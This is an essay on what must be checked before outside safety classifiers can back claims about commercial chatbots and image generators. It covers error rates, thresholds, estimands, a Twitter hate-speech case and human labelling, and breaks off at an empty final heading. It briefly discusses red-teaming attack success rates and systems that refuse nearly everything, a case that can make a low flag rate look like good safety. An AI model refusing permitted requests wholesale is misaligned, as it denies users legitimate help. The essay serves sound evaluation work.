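# What must be checked before third-party safety classifiers can support public claims about a commercial AI system

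## How outside classifiers are used to judge a commercial system

A safety classifier is a model or service that labels text or images as harmful or not. Companies that run chatbots and image generators use classifiers to screen users' requests and the system's outputs. Many classifiers are free to download or use over the internet, so researchers, journalists, campaign groups and other firms also run them on the outputs of commercial products. They publish the share flagged as evidence about a product's safeguards, which are all the measures the company uses to try to prevent harmful output. The 2026 counts of sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok made for its users are a well-known example.

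The typical study has four steps. Evaluators collect outputs, either by prompting the product or by gathering what other people have made with it and posted. They run a classifier over the outputs, count the flags, and publish the count as a percentage. Suppose a group asks a chatbot 1,000 questions, the classifier flags 68 of the answers, and the group announces that 6.8% of the chatbot's answers are harmful. The group has measured the flag rate, which is the share of outputs that the classifier labels harmful. To estimate how many answers are actually harmful, the group would also need to know how often the classifier flags harmless answers and how often it misses harmful ones, and the four steps don't measure either.

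### Three kinds of classifier

Some developers train a language model specifically to classify content for safety. Researchers also call such a model a "judge" or a "guard model". An early example is Meta's Llama Guard, described in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). Its input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with a description of what is acceptable in each, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the system's reply, the conversation, and the required answer format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the violated categories. Messages and replies need separate assessments because a safe message can get an unsafe reply. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning. A study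 of a product's outputs therefore needs to assess the replies, since assessing the messages only measures what users ask for. The 2025 version accepts images as well as text and covers 14 hazard categories (Meta, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*).

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, labels whether a prompt is harmful and whether the response is harmful, and adds a third label for whether the response is a refusal. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) show why the third label is needed with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A chatbot may answer it properly or may refuse to assist with violence, and both responses are harmless. A low flag rate can therefore come from a system that handles requests well or from one that refuses nearly everything, and the harm label alone does not show which. Of the eleven tools that Rao and colleagues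 compared, only WildGuard and GPT-4 gave all three labels.

Both families largely build in their developer's definition of harm, although Llama Guard accepts a different list of categories in its prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lets whoever runs it supply the definition. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and must infer the policy from them, whereas this model takes a written policy together with the content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (ROOST works on open tools for online safety) lets the user choose between a 0 or 1, a category label, and a verdict with a short rationale.

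The gpt-oss-safeguard models classify text against a policy that the user writes, which is attractive for an outside study because the policy can use the same definition as the headline. The results then also depend on how the policy is worded, and a longer policy is not necessarily better. ROOST and OpenAI put the best length at 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words. Checking several policies in one run also reduces accuracy somewhat. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got every policy right at once on only 46.3% of the test items. The models read only text, so a study cannot use them to count images.

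The second kind of classifier is a hosted moderation service, which runs on the provider's computers. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation of a free service of this sort, lists 13 categories. A user sends text or an image and gets back an overall flag, a yes or no for each category, and a score between 0 and 1 for each. Two details in that documentation could spoil a study. A refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a count of flags may include answers in which the safeguards worked. And seven of the 13 categories apply to text only. For an image sent without text the service returns a score of 0 in those seven, which means that no check took place, though in a spreadsheet it looks like a clean result. Sexual content involving minors is one of the seven. (A newer copy of the guide from OpenAI refers to a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse.)

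Hosted services can also change or shut down. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. Perspective API, which is widely used to score comments for toxicity, will run until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to rerun studies that relied on it after that date.

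The last kind of classifier is a general language model with a definition of harm in its prompt. It is the easiest kind to set up but the hardest to characterise, because the researcher chooses both the prompt and the form of the output. Rao and colleagues, who used GPT-4 this way, tried various prompts and kept the one that performed best. How such a model compares with a specialised one seems to depend on the task and on who built the test. In Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, GPT-4 with a standard hazard list in its prompt flagged 15.2% of the harmless English responses, against 4.0% for Llama Guard 3. Meta used its own data and the hazard list it had trained Llama Guard to follow, and it acknowledges that any classifier should do better under its own policy. On one of their test sets, Rao and colleagues found that GPT-4 recognised refusals better than every other tool, including WildGuard.

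### From a score to a flag

Many classifiers first produce a score, then flag an output if its score is above a threshold. For Llama Guard 3, Meta takes the probability that the model assigns to the first word of its answer and treats it as the probability of "unsafe". Lowering the threshold catches more harmful outputs but also flags more harmless ones.

OpenAI's moderation guide gives the example of a single frame from a war film. The service scores the frame at about 0.86 for violence, which it flags, and about 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. A researcher who flagged every score above 0.3 would also count the frame as graphic violence, while one who used a threshold of 0.9 would not flag it at all.

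OpenAI's moderation service returns flags and scores but not the cut-offs used to turn scores into flags. Some software adds a second threshold. The software firm Mozilla.ai documents one such tool in *openai moderation*. The tool rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score exceeds the user's own threshold. The user's threshold can therefore add to OpenAI's flags but never remove one. If a study states only that it "used OpenAI's moderation service", readers can't tell which rule produced its number.

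Published accuracy figures may not establish a classifier's reliability either. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that the service's area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) on text is 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. AUPRC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it does not give the number of mistakes at the one in use.

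gpt-oss-safeguard has no such dial. Mozilla.ai's page on that model, *gpt oss safeguard*, explains that the tool leaves the score field empty because the model gives a verdict and no calibrated probability. The line between flagged and unflagged then lies in the wording of the policy, where it is harder to move by a known amount.

### The layers between a request and an output

The system under test is the whole commercial product whose outputs the study classifies. It includes the language model or image generator as well as the product's own classifiers, filters and settings.

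OpenAI describes its arrangement as "defense in depth". The company trains the model to respond safely, then adds input filters that check requests and output filters that check results. For image generation and the video generator Sora 2, an internal OpenAI model evaluates outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. OpenAI also enforces its rules at the account level. In its guidance for developers who build on GPT-5, OpenAI says that it sorts requests by risk, may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and can block individual users. An organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests after a warning, usually for more than seven days, loses all access to the model.

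Whether a filter checks the user's request or the model's answer affects what the user receives. Meta's model card, re-uploaded by project-free-llama as *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, explains the difference. An input filter blocks an unsafe request before the model answers. An output filter gives the model a chance to respond safely to an unsafe request, and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but also produced more refusals.

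An outsider sees almost none of a commercial system's safeguards. An error message or a suspended account shows that something intervened, though rarely what. A polite refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter that substituted a stock reply. A harmful output shows that every active safeguard let it through, but not which one should have caught it. If the researcher collects images that users have posted, the collection leaves out requests that the product blocked, so the flag rate can't show how many there were.

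If the company filters its outputs with the same classifier that the outside study uses, at the same threshold, the study will find almost no harmful outputs, because the filter has already removed those the classifier can recognise. Any harmful outputs that remain are ones the classifier misses.

### Counting the errors

Return to the group with 68 flags, and suppose that careful human readers now go through all 1,000 answers. Their judgements are the reference labels, the standard against which the classifier's labels are checked. Taking them as correct for the moment, every answer falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

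| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 19 (true positives) | 49 (false positives) | 68 |
| Not flagged | 1 (false negative) | 931 (true negatives) | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these numbers.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rate | share of all outputs that are harmful | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
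| Flag rate | share of all outputs that the classifier flags | 68 / 1,000 = 6.8% |
| Sensitivity | share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags | 19 / 20 = 95% |
| Specificity | share of harmless outputs that the classifier leaves unflagged | 931 / 980 = 95% |
| Precision | share of flagged outputs that are harmful | 19 / 68 = 28% |
| Accuracy | share of all outputs that the classifier labels correctly | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
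| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 0.43 |

Many papers call sensitivity "recall". They also often report error rates instead of sensitivity and specificity. The false negative rate is one minus sensitivity (here 5%), and the false positive rate is one minus specificity (also 5%).

F1 is the figure that classifier developers quote most readily. It is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, calculated as 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity). A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. For values of 28% and 95%, F1 is about 43%, while the ordinary average is about 61%. The formula does not include true negatives.

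A classifier that is right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless answers can still produce mostly false flags when harmful answers are rare. If 20 of a system's 1,000 answers are harmful, the classifier correctly flags 19 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so 49 of its 68 flags are false. A group that used those flags to announce that 6.8% of answers are harmful would overstate the true rate of 2% more than threefold. With enough human labels, the group could correct the flag rate for these errors, but the raw percentage includes all of them. High accuracy doesn't rule out this problem, since a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on the same answers.

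Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision changes with the true rate of harmful answers even if the classifier's behaviour stays the same. If 500 of the 1,000 answers had been harmful, the same classifier would have made 475 correct flags and 25 false ones, for a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.95. When sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, false flags outnumber correct ones whenever the true rate is below 5%.

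Published scores need careful reading because test sets tend to contain a much higher share of harmful outputs than a commercial product produces in ordinary use. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), for instance, compared classifiers on 100 examples, half of them harmful. That balance is sensible for studying both false positives and false negatives, but precision and F1 from such a set apply to a system whose outputs are harmful half the time.

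Meta's figures for Llama Guard 3 show how far precision can fall when harmful outputs are rarer than in the test set. On English responses, Meta reports a precision of 94.7%, a sensitivity of 93.1% and a false positive rate of 4.0%. These figures imply that a little over two fifths of the test items were harmful. If only 2% of a product's outputs were harmful, and the sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 32%. For Llama Guard 4, Meta reports a sensitivity of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% on English text, averaged over hazard categories. With 2% of outputs harmful, those rates would produce about 122 flags per 1,000 outputs, of which about 14 would be correct.

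## What exactly is being claimed

How much a classifier's errors matter depends on what the evaluators want to claim publicly. A batch of 122 flags, of which only 14 are correct, is a poor basis for stating what percentage of a product's outputs are harmful. If the claim is only that the product can produce harmful output, one of the 14 is enough, provided someone has read it and confirmed it is harmful.

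Public claims about a product's safety come in five kinds.

| Kind | Example | What the claim is about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | "The chatbot told a user how to build a bomb" | One output |
| Rate | "2% of the chatbot's answers are harmful" | The share of harmful outputs in some body of use |
| Comparison | "Chatbot A gives more harmful answers than chatbot B" | Two such shares |
| Change | "The chatbot has become less safe since March" | One product's share at two dates |
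| Cause | "The new filter halved the share of harmful answers" | The share with the filter, and the share the same product would have had without it |

For an existence claim, the classifier is just a search tool. It narrows thousands of outputs to a set that people can read, and its false positives only add to the reading. Its misses matter if the search finds nothing, because finding nothing doesn't show that the product never produces harmful output.

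A rate needs a denominator, which is easy to leave out of a headline. "2% of answers" might refer to answers to questions that testers wrote to provoke the chatbot, or to everything the chatbot told its users last month, and those two figures need not be close. A comparison needs two rates that share a definition and come from the same kind of use. Even then, a classifier that makes more mistakes on one product than on the other can make the products appear to differ when they don't.

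When a claim is about change over time, the change may be in the product, its users or the classifier. If a provider upgrades its hosted moderation service between two measurements, a group using the service could easily mistake a more sensitive classifier for a more dangerous chatbot.

Claims about cause are the hardest to support because nobody observes what the product would have done without the filter. The company can estimate this by running the product with and without the filter on comparable requests, but outsiders normally can't. They can sometimes support the weaker claim that a safeguard failed to stop a particular output, though even this requires more assumptions than it might seem.

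### The number computed and the number wanted

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines how evaluators get from a count to a judgement in red teaming, where testers try to make an AI system misbehave. It focuses on the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that a person or a classifier rates as successful. Suppose one method of attack scores 65% against a system and another scores 40%. It is indisputable that the first method scored higher, but this only describes these attacks and these ratings. It does not by itself establish that the first method is better.

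The paper's analogy is a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. A doctor who concludes that other patients would also live longer on the new treatment is making an inferential claim, because it goes beyond the people in the trial. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluative claim, so the doctor also has to consider side effects and perhaps cost.

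In the running example, "the classifier flagged 68 of 1,000 answers" is a descriptive claim, "about 7% of this chatbot's answers are harmful" is inferential, and "this chatbot is unsafe" is evaluative. Writers can easily present all three as a single finding. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour because it doesn't try to measure anything. They describe it as a kind of "existence proof".

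The exact quantity that a study tries to learn is its estimand, as opposed to the estimate, which is the number it computes. In the trial, the estimand is the survival rate among all the patients to whom the doctors want to generalise. For a test of an AI system, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through three things: a criterion *s* for what counts as an undesirable response, a distribution *D* of the requests that matter, and the conditions of the test, such as what the testers know and which methods they may use. With one attempt per request, the estimand is

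α = Pr[ s(L(x); x) = 1 ], with x drawn from D

Here L(x) is the system's response to request x, and s equals 1 if the response is undesirable and 0 if it is not. A study has neither s nor D. It has a classifier J and a list of n requests, and it computes

(1/n) × [ J(L(x₁); x₁) + … + J(L(xₙ); xₙ) ]

which is the flag rate. Most of the trouble comes from the two substitutions, J for s and the list for D.

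The paper gives two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands be worth comparing. A clinical trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however large its sample. So would a chatbot comparison between a rate that counts any success in many attempts and a rate that allows only one attempt. The second, measurement validity, requires that each computed rate measure its estimand.

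Each condition is useless without the other. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a precise but terrible definition by counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A computer could detect the word perfectly in two chatbots' answers to identical questions, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

Running the same test twice doesn't guarantee a valid claim about change. Suppose evaluators test a product and some months later run the same questions on a new version, not knowing that the developer has trained it on those questions. The second score no longer measures what the first one did. Sometimes a valid comparison even needs different procedures. A study of toxic speech in Canada needs one definition for English and French, but it can't use the same word list or, probably, the same classifier for both.

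A comparison that fails these conditions may still happen to reach the right conclusion. The rates just aren't a good reason to believe it.

### From a flag to a failed safeguard

Critics of a product often want to say that its safeguards failed. The argument from "the classifier flagged it" to "the safeguard failed" has five premises:

1. The flag is correct, meaning that the output is harmful by the classifier's own definition.
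2. The classifier's definition matches the definition in the public claim.
3. The product produced the output as the company deploys it.
4. The company intended the safeguard to stop output of this kind.
5. The sample represents the use that the claim is about.

Premises 1 to 4 support the statement that a safeguard failed on a particular occasion. Any statement about how often it fails also needs premise 5.

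A refusal that repeats harmful words, such as a reply that the chatbot won't explain how to make nerve gas, is the obvious hard case for premise 1. Other classifiers besides OpenAI's moderation service can also flag refusals, so using a second one may not fix the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based classifier and one using GPT-4 both often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful output, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the running example, human readers reject 49 of the 68 flags and leave 19.

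Violent fiction can satisfy premise 1 but not premise 2. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a murder scene and gets a bloody one. A classifier whose violence category covers any depiction of injury is right to flag it. The flag supports a headline that the chatbot depicts violence, but it is irrelevant to a headline that the chatbot encourages violence. A more accurate classifier would not fix this mismatch, so the evaluators need to change either the headline or the definition.

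Instructions that sound harmful but are useless raise the same problem less obviously. Chouldechova and colleagues reread an example in which Meta's model Llama 3 answered a request for help with building an AI system for political lobbying. The answer outlined the steps, but in their view with far too little detail to help anyone without technical skills and experience of political campaigns. They call the case borderline, partly because OpenAI's policy, the standard applied to that request, forbade users to "perform or facilitate" certain political activities, and even very general instructions might count as facilitating. A useless answer is good evidence that a chatbot doesn't refuse dangerous questions, but to support a claim that it gives people dangerous abilities, someone with the relevant expertise must judge whether the instructions would work. If the group's claim is about dangerous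 help, and four of its 19 correct flags are fiction and three are useless instructions, 12 flags remain to support the claim.

Premise 3 is about how the evaluators got the output. Responses depend on settings such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the temperature (how random the wording is). A commercial product also has filters around the model. Suppose the tester got the murder scene through the interface for software developers, with a system prompt asking for extreme horror. The output is real and may be worth reporting, but it is evidence about the model under those settings. The company's consumer app might have blocked it. If the group collected all 1,000 answers this way, none of the remaining 12 counts against the app. Premise 3 tends to fail for a whole sample at once, whereas checking premises 1 and 2 removes flags one by one.

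The hard case for premise 4 is adult content that the company permits. Chouldechova and colleagues found several such requests in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, which another team had written to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Answering them would not violate any reasonable reading of the policies. Yet the team that wrote the prompts counted such answers as violations, and it reported violation rates of 80% to 94% for some categories, including adult content, without any attempt to get round the safeguards.

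Its ten prompts on political activities were little better. The team reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared each prompt with the version of the policy that was probably in force during the study. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly be fine for two. Llama 3, whose answers the team had published as examples, refused the one clear violation. Many of the other prompts began with "Can you", so a model could comply just by describing its abilities.

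A critic may reasonably argue that the company should forbid some of the content it permits, but that is a criticism of the policy. Examples of permitted content getting through the filter don't show whether the filter works. If five of the group's 12 remaining answers are adult content that the company allows, only seven can count as evidence that the filter failed.

If the answers came from the product as deployed, those seven are occasions on which a safeguard failed. Whether they amount to a failure rate of 0.7% depends on premise 5. If testers wrote the 1,000 questions to provoke the chatbot, 0.7% is the rate for provocative questions of that style and difficulty. Comparing categories within one study has the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the prompts on adult content and those on hate may differ in difficulty as much as a novice test and a graduate-level one, in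 which case a higher rate for adult content reflects the choice of prompts. They accept such a comparison if the prompts follow the distribution of real users' harmful requests, but outsiders rarely know that distribution.

### Twitter's hate speech figures in 2023

In a 2023 dispute about Twitter, the two sides estimated different quantities under the same name. The dispute concerned people's tweets rather than an AI system's outputs, but both Twitter and some of its critics relied on classifiers, and both sides made claims about safeguards.

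Elon Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022. That December the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, found that slurs against Black and transgender people had risen by some 60%. Musk's company sued CCDH the following summer, as Burnson (2023) reported in *Musk sues anti-hate speech nonprofit for illegally ‘scraping’ Twitter/X servers*. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk’s Twitter is at a crossroads*, cites a New York Times report that slurs against Black Americans had risen from 1,282 to 3,876 a day. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, and the firm CASM Technology used more than twenty machine-learning models to find antisemitic tweets in English. ISD's *Understanding antisemitism on Twitter after Musk* (2023) puts the weekly average at 6,204 before the takeover and 12,762 after it. Carl Miller, one of the researchers, described the tweets as "plausibly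 antisemitic" in his own article (Miller (2023)), a looser category than the headline suggests.

Twitter responded in March 2023 with an analysis by Sprinklr, a customer-relations software company. According to The Hindu, Sprinklr searched every public English tweet from January and February for 300 English slurs and found about 550,000 tweets with at least one. Sprinklr's definition, quoted by Social Media Today, counts a tweet as toxic if it demeans an individual, attacks a protected category or dehumanises marginalised groups. Its toxicity model classified about 15% of the tweets, or a little over 80,000, as toxic. Sprinklr described the rest as mainly non-toxic uses, such as casual greetings and reclaimed speech, in which people use a slur for their own group.

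Twitter then switched to its preferred measure, impressions, which is the number of times people saw a tweet. It reported that a hateful tweet got 67% fewer impressions than a non-toxic tweet containing a slur. The two figures imply that hateful tweets made up 15% of the tweets with slurs but got only about 5.5% of the impressions. Neither percentage is wrong, and both come from the same data and the same definition, but a company would naturally prefer the smaller one.

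The best-known figures came in July and covered a longer period, January 1 to May 31. PinkNews' *Twitter claims hate speech is 30 per cent lower* reported that Sprinklr estimated English-language hate speech at 0.003% of impressions, while Twitter's own estimate was 0.012%. Twitter presented the lower number as good news from an independent assessment. But in March, Twitter had said that Sprinklr's definition was narrower than its own, and a narrower definition gives a lower figure even when two models are applied to the same tweets. The fourfold gap is therefore weak evidence that Twitter had been overestimating its problem.

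In a later academic study, *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) used another measure. They collected English posts containing listed hate terms, then used Perspective API to drop those with a low toxicity score or a high score for sexual content. They found about 50% more hateful posts per week after the purchase than in the months before, while general activity rose by only 8%.

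| Who counted | What qualified as hateful | Unit | What the count leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCDH | Any mention of a listed slur | Tweets, including retweets | Context; hateful tweets without a listed slur; views |
| ISD and CASM | Text that the models rated antisemitic | Tweets | Other kinds of hate; views |
| Hickey and colleagues | A listed term plus a high toxicity score | Posts, including reposts | Hateful posts without a listed term or with a low score; views |
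| Sprinklr and Twitter | One of 300 slurs in a use the model rated toxic | Impressions | Hateful tweets without a listed slur; images; the number of tweets |

Twitter's main objection to its critics was that most uses of slurs aren't hate speech. This is a good objection to the CCDH's method. Hickey and colleagues read 100 random posts from their own collection before filtering it and found only 44 clearly harmful. The objection is much weaker against the ISD, which had done much more than count words.

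The critics also had good reason to object, because Sprinklr's search missed any antisemitic tweet that didn't contain one of its 300 slurs. Readers pointed this out in a note on Twitter's announcement, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), and added that Twitter had not published the list. Musk declared in June that "cis" and "cisgender" were slurs, so what counted as a slur was also in dispute. A former employee told Robison that the company had probably dropped hate against gay and transgender people from its definition, but this was a guess, and outsiders couldn't test it without the list.

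Twitter also claimed that hate speech impressions were 30% lower than before the acquisition. This is compatible with a 50% rise in hateful posts. If both figures were right and described the same posts, the average hateful post would have received about 53% fewer views than before (0.7 / 1.5 ≈ 0.47), and Twitter did say that it was limiting the reach of such posts. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes as a substitute, and likes on hateful posts rose by 70%. That would be surprising if views had fallen by 30%, but it doesn't refute Twitter's claim, because Twitter and the researchers tracked different sets of posts. An expert at the Anti-Defamation League told the Press Herald that outsiders could not check which tweets Twitter had restricted, and from February 2023 Twitter charged researchers for data they had previously received free.

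The evidence about cause was even weaker. PinkNews reports that Twitter credited its June expansion of a policy restricting the reach of hateful tweets. That expansion can't explain figures that end on May 31, though earlier enforcement of the same policy might. Hickey and colleagues were more careful. The rise they measured began just before Musk bought the company, and they decline to attribute it to any policy because they couldn't see what had changed inside Twitter.

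Social Media Today quotes Sprinklr as saying of its model that attention to context had allowed it to "eliminate false positives and negatives". The quotation comes with no figures for sensitivity, specificity or precision, and the coverage by The Hindu, PinkNews and Robison gives none either. Social Media Today also carried a statement in which Twitter conceded that no model is perfect. Hickey and colleagues published a check of their filter, in which they read 100 random posts that had passed it and judged 91 harmful. That gives a rough precision of 91%, but it doesn't measure how many harmful posts the filter excluded.

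## Human labels and the corrected rate

Hickey and colleagues checked only posts that their filter had kept, so their check covered only one of a classifier's two kinds of mistake. Evaluators need to know about both kinds to estimate the true rate from a flag rate, so they need people to label some of the outputs. They then treat these reference labels as the truth in every later calculation, so any bias in the labels carries over into the result.

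### Building the reference labels

The labelled outputs should come from the system under test and be collected in the same way as the outputs behind the headline figure. The simplest way is to draw them at random from the study's own outputs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to posts that break its rules, using a language model as the classifier. Pinterest checks the model on posts drawn by the same random procedure as those used for the estimate. Checking whatever posts were convenient would give the wrong error rates if the model made more mistakes on popular or risky posts.

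Labellers need written criteria before they start. The criteria should repeat the definition in the public claim and settle how to label predictable cases, such as a refusal that repeats the harmful request, a murder scene in a novel, or instructions too vague to help anyone. If labellers settle these cases as they go, their definition may change during the work.

An existing record, such as a list of posts the platform removed, can contain errors that make a classifier look less accurate than it is. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and compared the labels with a field in the employers' own postings data. Of the postings that the model labeled remote but the field did not, 86% were remote according to their text. An evaluator who trusted the field would have counted these correct labels as model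 errors.

At least two people should label each output independently, without seeing the classifier's verdict. A labeller who knows the classifier flagged an output will probably look harder for something wrong with it. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), which audits automated labels on about 19,000 publications, the human reviewer saw the source text, the variable's name and the relevant legal passages, but not the AI's labels or its reasons.

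The labellers shouldn't know which product made the output either. Campaign volunteers may already believe that a company is reckless, and its own staff may believe the opposite. Evaluators can remove names, logos and watermarks, and mix in outputs from other products. This helps, although some labellers may still recognise a chatbot's style. Farahat offers some evidence that such knowledge matters. In a study of remote-job pay, a person's judgements of which jobs were remote varied with pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden. Farahat calls this suggestive but not conclusive.

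### Measuring agreement

Two labellers who agree on 90% of outputs may sound reliable, but if nearly all the outputs are harmless they would agree on most of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people look for defects in 80 test conversations with their employer's chatbot, which takes food and drink orders. The labellers could not see the scores from the company's automated judge. These defects aren't safety harms, but the same arithmetic applies.

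| | Second labeller: defect | Second labeller: no defect | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First labeller: defect | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| First labeller: no defect | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Total | 9 | 71 | 80 |

The labellers agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, or 90%. The first reported a defect in 18.75% of conversations and the second in 11.25%. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have reported a defect 2.1% of the time and no defect 72.1% of the time, so they would have agreed by chance about 74% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.61 when calculated from the unrounded figures. With only 80 conversations, its 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.83, a range from poor to very good agreement.

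Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one answer is much more common than the other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), scientists rated individual criticisms from peer reviews. Two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct for 85.8% of 908 items, but kappa was only 0.28 because they rated most criticisms correct. Kim and colleagues preferred Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is less sensitive to this imbalance, and it was 0.82.

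When harms are rare, two labellers can have high percentage agreement and a high AC1 while often disagreeing about which answers are harmful. Suppose each labeller calls 20 of 1,000 answers harmful, but only 10 of these are the same answers. They agree on 98% of all answers, and kappa is 0.49, but they agree on only 10 of the 30 answers that at least one of them called harmful. A study should publish how many answers were called harmful by both labellers, only the first, only the second, and neither, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

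It should also keep the original labels after the labellers have resolved their disagreements. Zhang and colleagues report that seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one labeller had missed. If a conversation counts as defective only when both labellers say so, 8 of the 80 are defective. If one labeller is enough, 16 are, and after the disagreements are resolved, 15 are. The choice of rule alone can therefore double the rate that is treated as true. Pinterest takes the majority vote of three human labels, which is reasonable if the evaluators choose that rule in advance.

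### Whose judgement counts

Some people would object that there is no true rate to estimate, because people disagree about what is harmful. There is good evidence that they do. In the DICES dataset, 112 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations on sensitive topics. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, compared each person's ratings with the average of all 112. The median correlation was only 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Earlier work on the same data found that groups also differ. White men, for example, were more likely to rate a conversation safe.

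However, when Movva and colleagues split the raters into two random halves, the averages of the two halves correlated at 0.95. A large panel gives a stable answer even though its members disagree. Three randomly chosen raters did better than one but fell well short of the full panel, with a correlation of 0.72.

The objection applies to the word "harmful" on its own, but a study can still measure harm if its estimand names whose judgement counts. For example, it can estimate "the share of answers that most British adults would call unsafe" or "the share that a trained reviewer would find in breach of the company's policy". The first needs a large, representative panel, while a few well-trained people may be enough for the second. The two shares can differ a lot, and neither is the correct one in general.

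The classifier's error rates also depend on this choice. GPT-4 rated 27 of the conversations safe when most raters called them unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for medical, legal or other advice, and the chatbot had given an innocuous reply. The raters apparently didn't want a chatbot to advise on such things at all. GPT-4 rated another 21 conversations unsafe when most raters called them safe, typically because it was stricter about stereotypes and hateful remarks. A panel that shared GPT-4's standards would find fewer errors in the same verdicts.

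DICES probably overstates how much raters would disagree about narrower claims. It counts a conversation as unsafe if any of five criteria applies, one of which is political affiliation, and its topics were chosen to be sensitive. I expect less disagreement about whether an image shows a naked person than about whether a chatbot should give relationship advice.

### Why unflagged outputs need labels too

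Reading only the flagged outputs is cheap, and it is the check that most people think of first. In the running example, the group would read its 68 flagged answers, find 19 harmful ones, and correctly report a precision of 28%. It would still not know the classifier's sensitivity or the true rate:

| | If the classifier missed 1 harmful answer | If it missed 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers among the 68 flags | 19 | 19 |
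| Precision | 28% | 28% |
| Harmful answers in total | 20 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 32% |
| True rate | 2% | 5.9% |

If the group assumed that it had seen all the harmful answers, it would calculate the classifier's sensitivity as 100% in both cases. This error is called verification bias. The term comes from medicine, where the bias arises when only patients with a positive screening test get the definitive examination.

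Farahat's job postings are a real case. The model's false positive rate was below 1% in every group of postings, so checking only the flagged postings would have shown the label to be very precise. But the model missed 55% of the remote postings, and the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs. A safety classifier could plausibly miss one dangerous paragraph in a chatbot's long reply in the same way. The study would then miss the most detailed answers, which may be the ones that matter most.

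A classifier that makes no mistakes in a sample may still make them elsewhere. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless outputs, the chance of seeing no false flag among *n* harmless outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after zero events in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). A classifier that makes no false flags among 300 harmless outputs may therefore still have a false positive rate of 1%. If the study's flag rate is 2%, false flags could then make up about half of all flags. The rule also applies to misses. A classifier that catches all 20 harmful outputs in a labelled set may still miss about 15% of harmful outputs in general.

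### Correcting the flag rate

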